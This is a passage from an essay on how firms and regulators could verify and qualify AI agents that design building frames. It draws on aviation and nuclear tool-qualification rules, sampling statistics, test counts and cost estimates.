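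The verifier could also use software to check the members. A conventional program that compares each member with the building code gives the same answer every time, so it is much easier to qualify than a language model. People could then concentrate on the loads, supports and load path. But the firm would have to show that the program checks everything an engineer would have checked, because most of the designs that passed the checks built into Jiang and colleagues' agent failed at least one of three other checks.

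A busy reviewer might look closely at 62 of the 620 members and approve the rest. If one member is wrong, a random sample of that size has a 10% chance of including it. If five are wrong, the chance of including at least one is about 41%. Sampling works much better against an error that affects every beam, such as wrongly fixed ends, because any sample of beams will contain it, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. The firm is relying on the agent to avoid isolated errors in the other 558 members, and under the aviation rule the agent would need its own evidence.

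An AI system that checks the frame would fall under the criteria for checking tools. If it only replaces a manual search for overloaded members, TQL-5 would be enough. If the firm also skips building a separate model because the system reported no problems, the system would need the equivalent of TQL-4, since the firm has dropped a check that might have found other errors.

### What evidence an agent would need

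A maker that wanted engineers to rely on its agent would first have to define a narrow intended use, such as regular steel office frames of up to 12 storeys in areas with little earthquake risk. It would then need a set of test briefs within those limits, with reference designs by engineers. The test briefs should include contradictory instructions, missing loads and awkward supports, as real briefs do.

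The number of tests needed depends on how rare serious errors must be. If an agent makes a serious error in a fraction p of designs, the chance that it completes n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the agent must complete 299 representative designs without a serious error. To show that p is below 0.1%, it must complete 2,995. At the 97.3% success rate of the best language model in Qin and colleagues' tests, an agent would fail about eight of the 299. Newer agents probably do better, but their makers would have to run the tests to confirm it.

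Even a perfect test score would fall short of TQL-1, which requires the maker to trace each requirement to particular parts of the code. A language model has no line of code that decides how to support a beam. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI-based systems because developers build them from data rather than requirements. Test results are closer to the evidence in commercial-grade dedication, which depends on showing that a program has certain properties and does not require the buyer to see how the maker wrote it.

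Frequent updates make even this evidence hard to keep current. If a reviewer needs three hours to assess each of the 299 designs, the whole set takes 897 hours, or about 22 working weeks. A maker that changes the agent's underlying language model every three months would release the next version before the reviewer had finished. Later rounds would be faster, because software could compare most of the new designs with the reference designs. But the maker would have to add new briefs regularly and keep them from the people who improve the agent. Otherwise, a good score might only show that they had tuned the agent to the test.

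A firm also has to know which version of a tool it is using. The maker of an online tool may change the language model, its instructions or the analysis software without telling customers, and an engineer can't apply test results to an unidentified version. The firm could require notice of changes in its contract, or run a fixed copy of a language model on its own computers. Either way, it would still have to choose between using untested updates and delaying fixes, as with Japan's certified software.

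Variable output is another difficulty. DO-178B, the previous edition of the aircraft software standard, allowed developers to qualify only tools that always produced the same output from the same input. One successful test of such a tool showed that it could handle that case. A successful test of an AI agent shows much less, because the same language model can pass a brief on one attempt and fail it on the next, as Qin and colleagues found. A failure rate measured over 299 different briefs accounts for this variation, provided engineers use the agent as the testers did. If engineers run it repeatedly and keep whichever design looks cheapest, they may be selecting runs that omitted a load, and the measured rate no longer applies.

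### What the regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has come closest to a direct answer. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it applied the existing rule to AI tools in approved organisations (EASA, 2026). A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output for safety without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Authorities could reasonably ask this about a reviewer who has three hours to check 620 members.

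The conference paper is not a regulation. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it is not mainly about engineers' design tools.

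Standards for AI tools are also being developed. June 2026 slides by ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also give the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI. The ISO appendix could be more useful to structural engineers than the aviation standard, because it concerns tools and is not specific to aircraft.

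The NRC has moved more slowly on AI in design. It held a public workshop in September 2025 on a study of gaps in its regulations, and says the study will inform possible changes to guidance and inspections. A year later, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* described plans that mostly concerned the agency's own work, such as helping its reviewers find information faster. Criterion III makes no exception for AI, so an AI-generated design for a nuclear plant would need the same verification as any other. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, so parts of the wider system may soon change.

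*DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) describes a US government test in March in which an AI system turned a reactor's safety analysis into a 208-page draft for a licence application. The system did in one day what usually takes weeks, and it identified missing information. Experts are supposed to validate such drafts. At ten minutes a page, an expert would need about 35 hours to read this one, considerably longer than the AI took to write it.

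### Whether buildings can bear the cost

A structural engineer might object that structural firms cannot afford to follow nuclear and aviation rules. An aircraft maker can spread the cost of verifying its software over thousands of aircraft, but a building's design is normally used once. Fees are low, and the client may choose the cheapest firm. On this view, the rules suit industries that can spend years on a single design, and would put small firms out of business.

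Rough figures can test this, though real costs vary widely. The ten-storey building has 5,400 m² of floor. At $3,000 per square metre, it would cost $16.2 million to build, and a structural fee of 1% would be $162,000. Full verification taking 120 hours at $200 an hour would cost $24,000, which is about 15% of the engineer's fee but only about 0.15% of the construction cost. A client can easily afford this, but a design firm that has to absorb it in a competitive bid may not be able to, and will be tempted to examine a sample and call it full verification.

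The cost of qualifying the agent can be spread over all the buildings it designs. Suppose the maker updates the agent four times a year and spends $500,000 testing each update. If the tool designs 1,000 buildings a year, testing costs $2,000 a building. If it designs only 50, testing costs $40,000 a building, which is more than full verification would cost. On these figures, the two costs are equal at about 83 buildings a year. Testing is therefore realistic for widely used tools, and the maker should pay for most of it. Users of a specialised tool would do better to verify each design. Even with a well-tested agent, someone would still need to confirm the loads and supports for each building.

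Engineers can also answer the objection by matching the rigour of the check to the consequences of a mistake. Appendix A already requires nuclear quality standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions", and DO-178C has no objectives for software that can't affect safety. For a garden pavilion, an engineer could check an agent's design by hand in an hour and need no evidence about the agent. Nuclear engineers also grade the parts of a plant separately. Similarly, in the ten-storey frame, the verifier could recalculate every ground-floor column, the bracing and the main connections, but check only a sample of the beams that support a small area of floor. The loads and supports would still need a full check, because a mistake there can affect every member.

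Grading is a good answer to most of the cost objection if the grade is right. Holloway and Graydon note that if a safety assessment wrongly puts critical software at Level D, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and to miss them. Grading each building separately can also understate the harm a shared tool could do. A wrong default in an agent that designs two-storey houses might endanger four people in each house. If builders use the agent for 1,000 houses before anyone notices the error, it could endanger 4,000 people, several times as many as would work in the ten-storey office. The check on each house could reasonably stay light, but the evidence required for the agent should reflect all the houses it designs.
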